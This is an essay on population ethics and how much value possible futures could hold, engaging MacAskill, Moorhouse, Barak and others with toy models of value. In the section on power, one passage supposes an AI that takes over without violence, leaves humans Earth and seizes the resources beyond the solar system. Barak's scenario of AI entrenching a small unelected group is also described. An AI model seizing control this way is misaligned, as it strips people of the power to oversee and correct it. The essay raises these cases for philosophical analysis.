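Dickens's own rough estimates were more pessimistic than the survey's. He gave a probability of 1 in 2 to a fast existential catastrophe, 1 in 3 to a long-lasting civilisation with negative or only slightly positive value, 1 in 6 to a fairly good civilisation that falls well short of its potential, and 1 in 50 to one that achieves its potential. The figures add up to slightly more than 1 because Dickens didn't want them to look too precise. They imply that if humanity avoided a fast catastrophe, it would have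 about a 4% chance of achieving its potential.

### Flaws that leave everyone content

Dickens argued that disappointment is a serious possibility. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further in "No Easy Eutopia", arguing that, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great. They accept that this conflicts with intuition. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

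The argument begins with a list of flaws that a common-sense utopia might have. Its inhabitants could be content with every one, so freedom and material abundance wouldn't necessarily fix the flaws.

A civilisation that stays small is the simplest case, since its inhabitants have no personal reason to expand. Research on charitable giving also suggests that the amount people would pay for a project often changes little with the size of its benefits.

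Even a civilisation that expands could choose the wrong population. Besides misjudging the trade-off between numbers and happiness, it could make lives too long or too short. Suppose that a life of 10,000 years contains only ten times as much wellbeing as a life of 100 years, perhaps because new experiences become rarer. The resources for one long life could support a hundred shorter lives, one after another. On the total view, a society of very long-lived people would achieve only a tenth of the value it could have had. But each of its members would be better off than anyone in the shorter-lived society, so they would be unlikely to vote for shorter lives. They would also have no settled theory to consult, because philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several conditions that each seem obvious.

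Contentment is an even worse guide if a society has the wrong idea of wellbeing. People who can design their descendants can make them satisfied with almost anything. Happiness machines wouldn't miss the art and friendship they lacked, and people who had both might never realise that their resources could have supported far more intense happiness. A commenter on Dickens's essay thought that a future built around any one precise definition of flourishing would probably achieve much less than 1% of the possible value by most other definitions.

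Mistakes about space could be especially hard to undo. The first settlers may capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and settlement could begin within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, most star systems might go to the few people most willing and able to grab them. Dividing everything equally among the people alive at the time could also fail if they had little opportunity to trade, because many shares would go to owners who had no use for them or squandered them. Life on Earth could be excellent under either arrangement, since it wouldn't depend on resources from other galaxies. Some environmentalists would object to both and prefer to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would believe that such a reserve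 wasted almost all the value those resources could have produced.

A broadly liberal society might also ban the most valuable goods. Most countries ban most recreational drugs, and a future government might prohibit a new kind of experience because it seemed unnatural or threatened public order. People who had never had the experience would not feel deprived of it.

Or a society might identify the kind of life with the highest wellbeing and fill its territory with copies of that life. Every copy would be as happy as possible, and none of them might mind being identical. But if variety is valuable in itself, billions of identical lives might add little value beyond the first few.

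Impatience could lose just as much value. Suppose that people in 2100 value each year 2% less than the one before. They could gain one unit of value the following year by giving up half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards. To them, the loss is worth only about 0.4 units, so they accept. Someone who valued all years equally would count a loss of about 500,000 units over a million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example in which the losses begin in 2250, but people who discount at 2% would narrowly reject that trade.

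The first generation with the power to make its values permanent might do so before thinking carefully about them. Their descendants would grow up with those values and probably approve of them. Values left free to change could also drift until the future contained little of worth. A society that worried too much about moral error could become meddlesome and paranoid, and lose the freedom and openness that moral progress depends on.

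Moorhouse and MacAskill add further possibilities, including the mistreatment of digital minds and extreme inequality between enhanced and unenhanced people, and they expect they have missed many more. They argue that for most of these issues, no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

The list is a good reason to think that any future would look badly flawed to somebody, but it is less clear how many of the flaws matter on any single moral view. A hedonist who accepts the total view cares a great deal about the size of civilisation and the quality of experience, but doesn't value variety or equality for their own sake. So each view requires getting fewer things right than the full list suggests.

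### Comfortable people without power

Everyone in common-sense utopia has wide personal freedom, but the description leaves open who governs. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) writes that a world controlled by AI, or by a small group of unelected people, is "not a good future in my books", even if everyone is materially well off.

Barak describes how a democracy could lose control of its government. A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials to carry out the work, and officials can leak documents or resign, while AI systems in the same jobs might do neither. Laws written before AI may not account for automated mass surveillance, and courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to it. A few people with access to the most advanced AI could also gain a large political advantage over everyone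 else. All of this could happen without people becoming poor, and Barak expects that any massive economic disruption from AI would come with enough growth to pay for a much larger social safety net.

How much value such a future loses depends partly on the correct account of wellbeing. If a benevolent ruler's subjects are happy, a hedonist sees no loss in their lack of power in itself, but someone who thinks autonomy or self-government is part of a good life sees a serious loss, however kind the ruler is. Barak doesn't estimate how large the loss is, but he includes concentration of power among the very bad outcomes of AI, so he may see it as closer to a catastrophe than to a shortfall.

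MacAskill considers a related case in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. An AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and let people keep a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it controlled the resources beyond the solar system. It might then turn those resources into something worthless, such as paperclips, or use them to build a flourishing civilisation of its own. People on Earth could live equally well in both cases, but if the total amount of value matters, the second future could be vastly better.

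This difference affects the kind of AI each wants. MacAskill favours giving AI systems good values partly because those values would improve a future in which AI took control. Barak also wants AI systems to have good character, but he considers it a hopeless defence against the concentration of power. He would rather give strong AI to the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government, so that people can keep control themselves.

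### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value is the product of several factors, so a single flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. A civilisation might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because one score is very low.

They compare this with wealth, which is distributed roughly as if it came from several causes multiplied together. People who do well on every cause can end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. Wellbeing may be similar. Someone with good health, loving relationships and plenty of money may still have a life closer to the average than to the best if they suffer from severe depression.

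To show how quickly value disappears, they use a toy model. Each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and no factor affecting any other. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 and the average value of the future is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, and only one in a thousand has a value above 0.48.

The same model gives the proportion of futures that are mostly great. The probability that the product V of five such numbers is greater than x is

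P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/x)

The formula follows from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of each factor has an exponential distribution, and the sum of five of them has a gamma distribution.

In this example Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the best feasible future. A mostly-great future must therefore have a value above 0.24. For x = 0.24, L is 1.427, so

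P(V > 0.24) ≈ 1 − 0.24 × (1 + 1.427 + 1.018 + 0.484 + 0.173) ≈ 0.015

About 1.5% of futures in this model are mostly great. But elsewhere the essay uses a stricter benchmark, defining the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 here. That raises the threshold for a mostly-great future to 0.32, which only about 0.6% of futures exceed. The average future is then worth about 5% of the best feasible one, compared with about 7% under the looser benchmark.

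The correction is small but relevant to their argument. They call a moral view fussy if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best on that view. As a rough test, they suggest that the probability of a mostly-great future should be less than 1%. The model meets that test at the 99.99th percentile but not at the 99.9th.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the model only as an illustration, and other reasonable assumptions give very different results. The table below compares five versions, each with five factors. In each version, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile.

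| Assumptions | Average value, as a share of the best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors between 0 and 1, multiplied | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Factors between 0 and 1 that are always equal to one another, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent factors between 0.5 and 1, multiplied | 0.29 | 8% |
| Geometric mean of independent factors between 0 and 1 | 0.44 | 35% |
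| Ordinary average of independent factors between 0 and 1 | 0.55 | 62% |

Independence is hard to defend, because the same people and institutions would probably make many of the important decisions. Whether a society has honest public debate and reliable AI advisers, for example, might affect how well it does on most issues. In the extreme case where all five factors are equal, the average factor is still 0.5, but the average value rises from 1/32 to 1/6. Most futures are still poor, and half have a value below 1/32. The average rises because a society that does well on one factor does equally well on the others.

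MacAskill acknowledges this in the Forethought essay, along with the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker could produce more expected value than many separate ones, even while doing worse on each issue. Suppose there are five issues and a mistake on any one of them destroys all value. If five groups each decide one issue, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, they all succeed about 3% of the time. A single ruler who has a 40% chance of being right about all five issues, and is otherwise wrong about all five, succeeds 40% of the time.

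MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should seek such power. He warns that they may misjudge how ethically they would use it or who deserves it, and he generally prefers cooperative strategies. If Barak is right, rule by a few people would be a serious flaw in itself, so it could lower one factor while making the others more likely to all be high.

The model uses a uniform distribution mainly for convenience. For some factors this is probably too optimistic. On the total view, a civilisation that never leaves the solar system scores almost zero for size, so a number from the middle of the range would greatly exaggerate its value. For other factors it may be too pessimistic, because people could limit the damage. A commenter on Dickens's essay suggested dividing the future's resources among groups with competing accounts of flourishing. With three groups and equal shares, each could get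 at least about a third of what it would get from controlling everything, provided the groups avoided wasteful conflict and none strongly objected to what the others created. If every factor were at least 0.5, the average future would be worth 29% of the best feasible one. The model also excludes negative factors, although some futures could be worse than extinction.

Random numbers are also a poor guide if people deliberately aim for the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply their claim about narrow targets only to futures in which people try no harder than they do today to achieve the best outcomes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but powered flight is common because engineers aim for it.

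Multiplication is most convincing when it is plain arithmetic. On the total view, for example, the value of a population is the number of people times their average wellbeing, so a very low figure for either greatly reduces the total. Multiplication is less convincing for goods such as autonomy and variety, because it implies that no amount of autonomy could make up for a complete lack of variety. It also implies that a world with a score of 0.5 on all five factors is no better than a gamble with about a 3% chance of perfection and a 97% chance of extinction.

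Someone who agrees that every factor is essential could still find that judgement too severe and prefer the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product. A score of zero on any factor still makes the future worthless, but five scores of 0.5 give a value of 0.5 instead of 0.03. The geometric mean and the product rank guaranteed futures in the same order. They differ only in which gambles they make worth taking, but switching from the product to the geometric mean raises the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.6% to 35%.

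Allowing some goods to replace others also reduces the loss. If half of a future's value came from the product and half from an ordinary average, the average future would be worth about a third of the best feasible one. With an ordinary average alone, it would be worth 55%, and only in this version in the table is a mostly-great future more likely than not. The claim that most surviving futures lose most of their value therefore holds under four of the five sets of assumptions, but the claim that nearly all of them lose nearly everything holds only under assumptions close to those of the original model.

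The number of factors also matters. With ten factors instead of five, the average future would be worth less than 1% of the best feasible one. The 99.99th percentile would have a raw value of only about 0.11, so a future with perfect scores would be worth about nine times as much as the best feasible one. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* wondered whether a great deal of value might lie beyond that percentile, and with ten factors, some value would.

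Another commenter argued that the case for trying to improve such futures would be weaker if their value depended on getting a very long list of factors right. Correcting a few mistakes might then raise a future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, which is still a tiny gain. It would be far more valuable to protect a society that was already likely to get nearly everything right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the argument held for a hundred factors but might not for five. He thought people might do the most good where society already had all but one of the factors right, or by finding ways to improve many of them at once.

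## Is a free and abundant world close to the best possible?

Many people would refuse to give common-sense utopia a low score, whatever a model of value implied, because they would say that a world where everyone is free, rich and safe already has most of what matters. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call this position *easygoing liberalism*. Its defenders care mainly that people can live the lives they want, and less about which lives those are, so they think abundance and personal freedom are more or less enough for a mostly-great future.

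A moral view is *easygoing*, the opposite of fussy, if a wide range of likely futures come close to the best on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that nearly all plausible views are fussy. They divide the possible views into types and argue against each easygoing type, so their conclusion depends on all of these arguments.

### Why the answer might be yes

Even some people who reject the easygoing position find it intuitive. MacAskill and Assadi write that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

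On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, someone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 0.1% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, need only value common-sense utopia above 0.001. To value it above 0.5, they must also refuse a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Plenty of people would refuse that too. Some would want the guarantee even if the gamble had a 90% chance of success, and for them common-sense utopia is a near-best future.

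An easygoing reader can also point to two puzzles that arise if value has no upper limit. The first is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ units of value, such as 2ⁿ happy lives. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, making the total infinite. Anyone who simply maximises expected value should therefore give up a galaxy of happy people for one game, even though half of all games produce only two happy lives.

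*Fanaticism* is the willingness to give up something extremely good for a minute chance of something better. If value grows in proportion to resources, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, gives a more alarming case. On the total view, a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering is better than a billion galaxies of bliss, if the other possible outcome is good enough.

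A ceiling on value solves the St Petersburg puzzle. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 1,024 units. The first ten tosses still add 1 each to the expected value, but every longer game now yields 1,024. Longer games have a combined probability of 1/1,024, so together they add 1, bringing the total expected value to 11. A ceiling also limits fanaticism about good outcomes, because a small enough chance of reaching it is worth less than any fixed good that is certain.

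But a very high ceiling would do this just as well. If the ceiling were the value of a trillion flourishing galaxies, common-sense utopia would still have a negligible score. The easygoing reader needs a low ceiling, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that it must also lie within a fairly small range, since most surviving futures have to come close to it while the present world does not. The puzzles are no reason to put the ceiling in that range. The only support for putting it there is the direct judgement that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything could be.

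### If value grows with resources

If value has no upper limit, it could grow faster than resources, more slowly, or in proportion to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside faster growth because anyone who accepted it would risk extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside slower growth, because without a limit it still leads to fanaticism. That leaves *linear views*, on which attainable value is proportional to resources. The total view is the standard example. On a linear view, each large region of space and time adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere.

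About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a future that used all of them equally well. Those galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so a common-sense utopia around one star would be worth roughly 10⁻²² as much as that future.

This calculation assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to excellent use. It also assumes that a best feasible future includes settling most of them, which follows if humanity has more than about one chance in ten thousand of settling them and using them well. Anyone who accepts a linear view would find this step hard to dispute.

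Settling every galaxy might not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses of resources are far more valuable than nearly all the others, so that value has a *fat-tailed* distribution. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. A universe full of free and happy people who never looked for this arrangement could miss most of the achievable value.

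Even if free and happy people filled every galaxy, their universe would lose most of its possible value if a best feasible future would get more than twice as much from the same resources. On a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1, their universe is worth 0.67, and is mostly great, if the best future would get 1.5 times as much value. If it would get ten times as much, their universe is worth 0.1. MacAskill and Assadi examine a much stronger claim, that the best uses produce more than a thousand times as much value as other likely uses do on average.

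### How good the best experiences might be

The most direct evidence for a fat tail is people's reports about their own lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have traded the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brought him. Fyodor Dostoevsky described the happiness that came with his epilepsy as so strong that a few seconds of it might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but add that the two had remarkably similar brains, so very different minds might have experiences far beyond either man's.

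Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences by asking people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about their most intense pleasures and pains. Respondents scored each experience from 0 to 10 and estimated how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest. The researchers removed 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or unserious participants, leaving 97. The median estimate was twice as intense, for both pleasure and pain. Seven doublings multiply intensity by more than 100, so the researchers tentatively concluded that human experiences vary at least a hundredfold in intensity.

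The answers are hard to interpret. Among respondents with consistent answers, nearly nine in ten gave a larger ratio than their own scores implied, as when someone scores two pains 10 and 8 but calls the first twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people score extreme experiences too close together at the top of the scale, but they acknowledge that people may also exaggerate. The survey also didn't measure the resources needed to produce each experience. An experience that is twice as intense is no better a use of resources if it takes twice as much energy to produce.

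The main evidence against a fat tail comes from Weber–Fechner laws, which describe how people perceive light, sound and weight. Perceived intensity rises roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, so each tenfold increase in the power of a sound makes it seem louder by about the same amount. MacAskill and Assadi mention some indications that pleasure follows a similar pattern. If it does, continuing to strengthen the source of a pleasure would soon add little pleasure.

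These laws leave the matter open. The Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* describes another interpretation, in which people feel the full strength of an intense stimulus but can't detect small differences between intense stimuli. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that a logarithmic law might hold within one kind of experience while different kinds are far apart in value. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

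MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between two decades. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the other, you have the best possible experience for the first three days, and the rest is neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first decade seems to think that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi find the first decade better, or at least not clearly worse. But nobody who makes this choice knows what the best possible experience is like, and there was no evolutionary pressure for human joy to be as intense as it could be.

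They remain agnostic about the thousandfold claim but reject one argument for it. People don't choose how to use resources at random, so even though almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, almost every likely use of resources need not be. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the worthlessness of most possible uses in a footnote supporting their fat tail, and that part of their case is weak.

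A twofold difference is much easier to believe. People don't choose their homes, bodies or lifespans to produce as much value as possible per unit of energy, so a civilisation that did would probably get more than twice as much value from the same resources. Linear views are therefore probably fussy, even if the best experiences are nowhere near a thousand times better than ordinary happiness.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider one way a classical utilitarian might come to care less about scale. The utilitarian might aim for an infinite amount of value, or try to trade with distant civilisations or beings who are simulating our universe. A civilisation would pursue the most promising of these possibilities first, so additional resources would achieve less and less. But people would still have to pursue something very specific and unusual for the future to be mostly great, and those who only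 wanted comfortable lives would probably never attempt it.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Suppose instead that value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version of this view applies the ceiling to the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, humans can observe only a tiny fraction of the universe, which could be infinite. Other civilisations therefore very probably exist, and humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total value. Over such a small range, a curve that bends towards a ceiling is almost straight. Humanity's contribution would then count almost in proportion to its size, and the view would be as fussy as a linear one.

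Whether this argument works depends on the shape of the curve. Let W be the total wellbeing in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias, and suppose that a best feasible future would add 1,000. The real number could be vastly larger. The table shows the value of adding one utopia as a share of the value of adding 1,000. Both curves have a ceiling of 1.

| Value of the universe | If it is otherwise empty | If it already contains the equivalent of a million utopias |
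|---|---|---|
| W ÷ (W + 1) | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 − e^(−W) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With the fractional curve, a large background has the effect that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, and the score of a single utopia falls from 0.50 to 0.001. With the exponential curve, the background makes no difference. If the universe already contains wellbeing B, adding x raises its value by

e^(−B) × (1 − e^(−x))

The background appears only in e^(−B), which shrinks the value of everything humanity could do by the same proportion. A stretch of curve is nearly straight if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a large universe doesn't guarantee that. The argument therefore holds if the curve bends gradually on the scale of the whole universe, but it can fail if the curve bends sharply on the scale of a single utopia. The tanh function, which MacAskill and Assadi use to illustrate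 bounded value, behaves like the exponential curve when the background is large.

However, an easygoing reader might not want the exponential curve. On the same scale, a future that removed ten utopias' worth of wellbeing would have a value of 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a near-certainty of the best future. The fractional curve has a different problem, because it can make the best choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

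*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves related results about views on which a world's value is not a sum of separate contributions. One such view is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing. Suppose that ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. Raising them all to 2 would raise the average to 2. Adding new people with a wellbeing of 1.5 instead could never raise the average above 1.5, however many were added, so an average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people.

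But suppose there is also a background population that neither choice affects, such as animals that lived in the past or aliens in distant galaxies. If it has N members with an average wellbeing of z, and humanity adds m people with an average wellbeing of x, the overall average changes by

(x − z) × m ÷ (N + m)

When N is much larger than m, doubling the number of new people almost doubles this change. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if one population is better than another on a critical-level view with critical level z, it is also better on average utilitarianism once the background is large enough. They prove similar results for several egalitarian views, which come to agree with views that add up everyone's wellbeing but give more weight to the worse off.

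Under this formula, the value of common-sense utopia can depend heavily on the size of the background. Suppose the utopia contains 10¹⁵ lives over its whole history and a best feasible future contains 10³², with the same average wellbeing in both and a lower average in the background. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.999 if the background contains 10¹² lives, but only 0.00001 if it contains 10²⁰. Earth alone may provide a background that large if insects have wellbeing and count as much as people do, since quintillions of insects and other animals have been alive at any time in its recent history.

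Tarsney and Thomas's theorems apply only when the background population is large relative to the populations being compared, so they don't make every average utilitarian fussy. Tarsney and Thomas argue only that real background populations are at least substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. And if the background population has higher average wellbeing than the people humanity would add, then average utilitarianism implies that adding them makes the world worse.

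### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

An easygoing reader could stop distant aliens from affecting the result by applying the ceiling on value to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, what happens inside the bubble matters, however many others there are.

These views can favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and humanity's contribution has a ceiling of 5. Plan A adds 4 in either case, for a total of 4 or 14. Plan B adds 15 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 5 if the rest is worth 10, for a total of 15 or 5. An even chance of 5 or 15 is clearly better than an even chance of 4 or 14. But with the ceiling, Plan B's gain of 15 counts as only 5, so its expected contribution is 0, while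 Plan A's is 4. These views therefore favour Plan A, a ranking that someone who wants the universe to go well has no reason to accept.

Someone who accepts it anyway must decide how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let v be a function that rises towards a ceiling as goods increase and is negative for bads. For a future with g units of goods and b units of bads, there are two methods:

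- Adding them separately gives v(g) + v(−b).
- Adding them jointly gives v(g − b).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 goods and 1 bad to one with 5 goods and no bads. We can put numbers on this comparison by valuing x goods at v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2) and x bads at −v(x).

| Future | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad | 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5 goods and no bads | 0.92 | 0.92 |

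The future with more goods is better if one adds goods and bads jointly, but worse if one adds them separately. When they are added separately, doubling the goods from 5 to 10 adds very little value because the value of 5 goods is already near the ceiling, while the single bad counts heavily because the curve is steepest near zero. If the ceiling were much higher, 10 goods would be worth nearly twice as much as 5, and both methods would favour the future with more goods.

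Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to add goods and bads separately, but this method is extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose value has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and an equal quantity of bads is worth −0.5. If a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bads, the bads amount to one star system's worth. Even if the goods reach the ceiling, the future is worth only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If common-sense utopia were worth 0.8, the same proportion of bads would reduce the future's value to 0.2. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

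On this view, a common-sense utopia that stays small and contains almost no bads is mostly great, so easygoing liberals are right about that world. The view is still fussy because hardly any large civilisation could keep bads that rare.

The arithmetic is correct, but its result is also a reason to doubt the method. Suppose one part in a billion of common-sense utopia's resources goes to bads, which seems compatible with minimal suffering. One such utopia still scores almost exactly 0.5. A trillion identical ones contain a thousand star systems' worth of bads, so the value of the goods and the disvalue of the bads both reach their limits and cancel out. Together, the trillion utopias are worth about as much as extinction. Anyone who finds that absurd should reject separate addition, and then can't use it to show that great futures are rare.

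If goods have a ceiling but bads have no floor, an even smaller proportion of bads can spoil a future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and find it at least fairly plausible that ten times as many would be ten times as bad. Raising the ceiling on goods would help, but a view with a very high ceiling is almost linear, so a future would have to be very large to come close to the best possible.

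Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that adding goods and bads jointly probably does produce an easygoing view, since a future with many bads can still be mostly great if it has enough goods. They object that this approach leads to a problem they call *scale-tipping*. Suppose N goods offset one bad. A million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods then cancel out, leaving a future worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that whole future mostly great.

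Part of what makes this seem strange is also true of the total view, which has no ceiling. On that view, enough bliss can cancel out a million galaxies of misery, and one extra utopia then makes the future better than extinction. The ceiling adds only that this improvement is most of what anyone could achieve, and an easygoing reader already believes that about a utopia in an otherwise empty universe. The scale-tipping objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, at least for people who accept that goods can fully cancel out bads.

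The more serious difficulty is that humanity's survival could be worse in expectation than its extinction. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling and there is no floor on how bad suffering can make a future, the worst futures could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best are good. By MacAskill and Assadi's calculation, survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of ending up in the worst futures were more than one in 10²². A floor would avoid this but has strange results too. In a world already near the floor, it could be worth accepting a 50% risk of adding any amount of suffering for a 50% chance of adding enough goods to make up for the existing suffering.

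In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill proposes a different kind of bounded view, which he is developing with Tarsney. He pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, and near-duplicates add less and less light. Total value therefore has a ceiling, which avoids fanaticism because no tiny chance of a wonderful future can be worth an unlimited amount. Goods and bads saturate separately. But each experience lights only a very small area, so a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion fairly similar human lives would presumably leave most of the wheel dark and not be close to the best possible future.

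### What an easygoing reader can still say

Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing views are unlikely partly because so few of the possible views are easygoing. A reader could reply that the number of possible fussy views is irrelevant to whether any of them is true, since one easygoing view could be more plausible than all the fussy ones together.

Readers might also distrust any argument that depends on judgements about 10²² stars. MacAskill writes that he too worries about being led astray by such abstract reasoning, and that he isn't arguing for abandoning common sense. Every type of view in the argument has consequences that are hard to accept on a cosmic scale, so intuition doesn't clearly favour the fussy ones. But the feeling that a billion more flourishing galaxies would add little might come from the same insensitivity to scale that affects charitable giving. Distrusting cosmic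 intuitions is a reason to be less confident that common-sense utopia falls far short of the best possible future, but it doesn't give us reason to think it comes close.

Another reply is that some worlds are too different to compare. Someone might rank neither common-sense utopia nor a vast digital civilisation above the other, even if everyone in the utopia got one extra pleasant day. They can't consider the two equally good, because then the extra day would make the utopia better. This person can deny that common-sense utopia has lost most of the achievable value, but can't claim that it has most of it. Some measurement may still be possible, since Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown how some rankings with gaps allow numerical ratios.

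A reader could instead reject the rules for gambles that the value scale relies on. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome might refuse a coin flip between paradise and extinction, even if they agree that paradise would be millions of times better than common-sense utopia. The low scores would then no longer be convincing, and neither would the intuition about a 99.9% risk of extinction, because someone might refuse that gamble only out of caution about risk.

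The most direct way to reject the argument about scale is to hold a *person-affecting view*, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Leaving 20 billion galaxies empty deprives nobody who exists, so on such a view a civilisation loses no value by never filling them.

But this reply would also justify futures much worse than common-sense utopia. Choices made now affect who will be born, so within a few centuries two different futures could contain entirely different people. If the people in one are mildly content and those in the other are very happy, neither future is worse for anybody, and on a simple person-affecting view neither is worse overall. Where those distant generations are concerned, a world of dull lives barely worth living would therefore be as good as common-sense utopia or any other alternative.

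Quality of life still matters for people who will exist whichever future comes about. If technology could give them far longer and richer lives than they would have in common-sense utopia, that utopia could fall well short of the best future for them, even if nobody left the solar system.

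## The view that preventing suffering comes first

Someone who thinks an empty galaxy is no loss can still think it would be very bad for beings to suffer there. *Suffering-focused ethics* refers to moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. On these views, the suffering in a comfortable future may be worse than the absence of further happiness, even if the suffering is a small part of the whole.

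Writers who hold such views defend three claims that are easy to run together:

- Suffering counts for more than happiness of equal intensity.
- No amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.
- Futures that look acceptable are likely to contain suffering on a large scale.

### A comfortable world with a neglected minority

A small example shows how much depends on the moral claims. Suppose a world contains a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of +10 each, and five billion digital minds or farmed animals, whom the people seldom think about, with a wellbeing of −25 each. Total happiness is 1,000 billion units and total suffering is 125 billion.

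The table compares this world with an empty one, which has a value of zero. It also compares two improvements: doubling the number of happy people, and raising the minority to a neutral wellbeing of zero. All figures are in billions.

| Weight on suffering | Value of the world | Gain from doubling the happy population | Gain from ending the suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 875 | 1,000 | 125 |
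| Fourfold | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tenfold | −250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Absolute priority | Worse than an empty world | Can't make up for the suffering | Comes before any gain in happiness |

This world contains eight times as much happiness as suffering, so it becomes worse than nothing once suffering is given more than eight times the weight of happiness. Above that weight, helping the minority also does more good than adding another hundred billion happy people. The result in the last row depends on counting a wellbeing of −25 as extreme suffering. If the threshold were −50, someone could give absolute priority to extreme suffering and still think this world was good.

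### Does suffering weigh more than happiness?

In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Lukas Gloor argues that preventing suffering comes first. He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works mainly on preventing future suffering. He imagines a thousand Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that is about to collapse. Nobody can save them, but a harmless gas would give them euphoria for their last ten minutes. Releasing the gas seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible.

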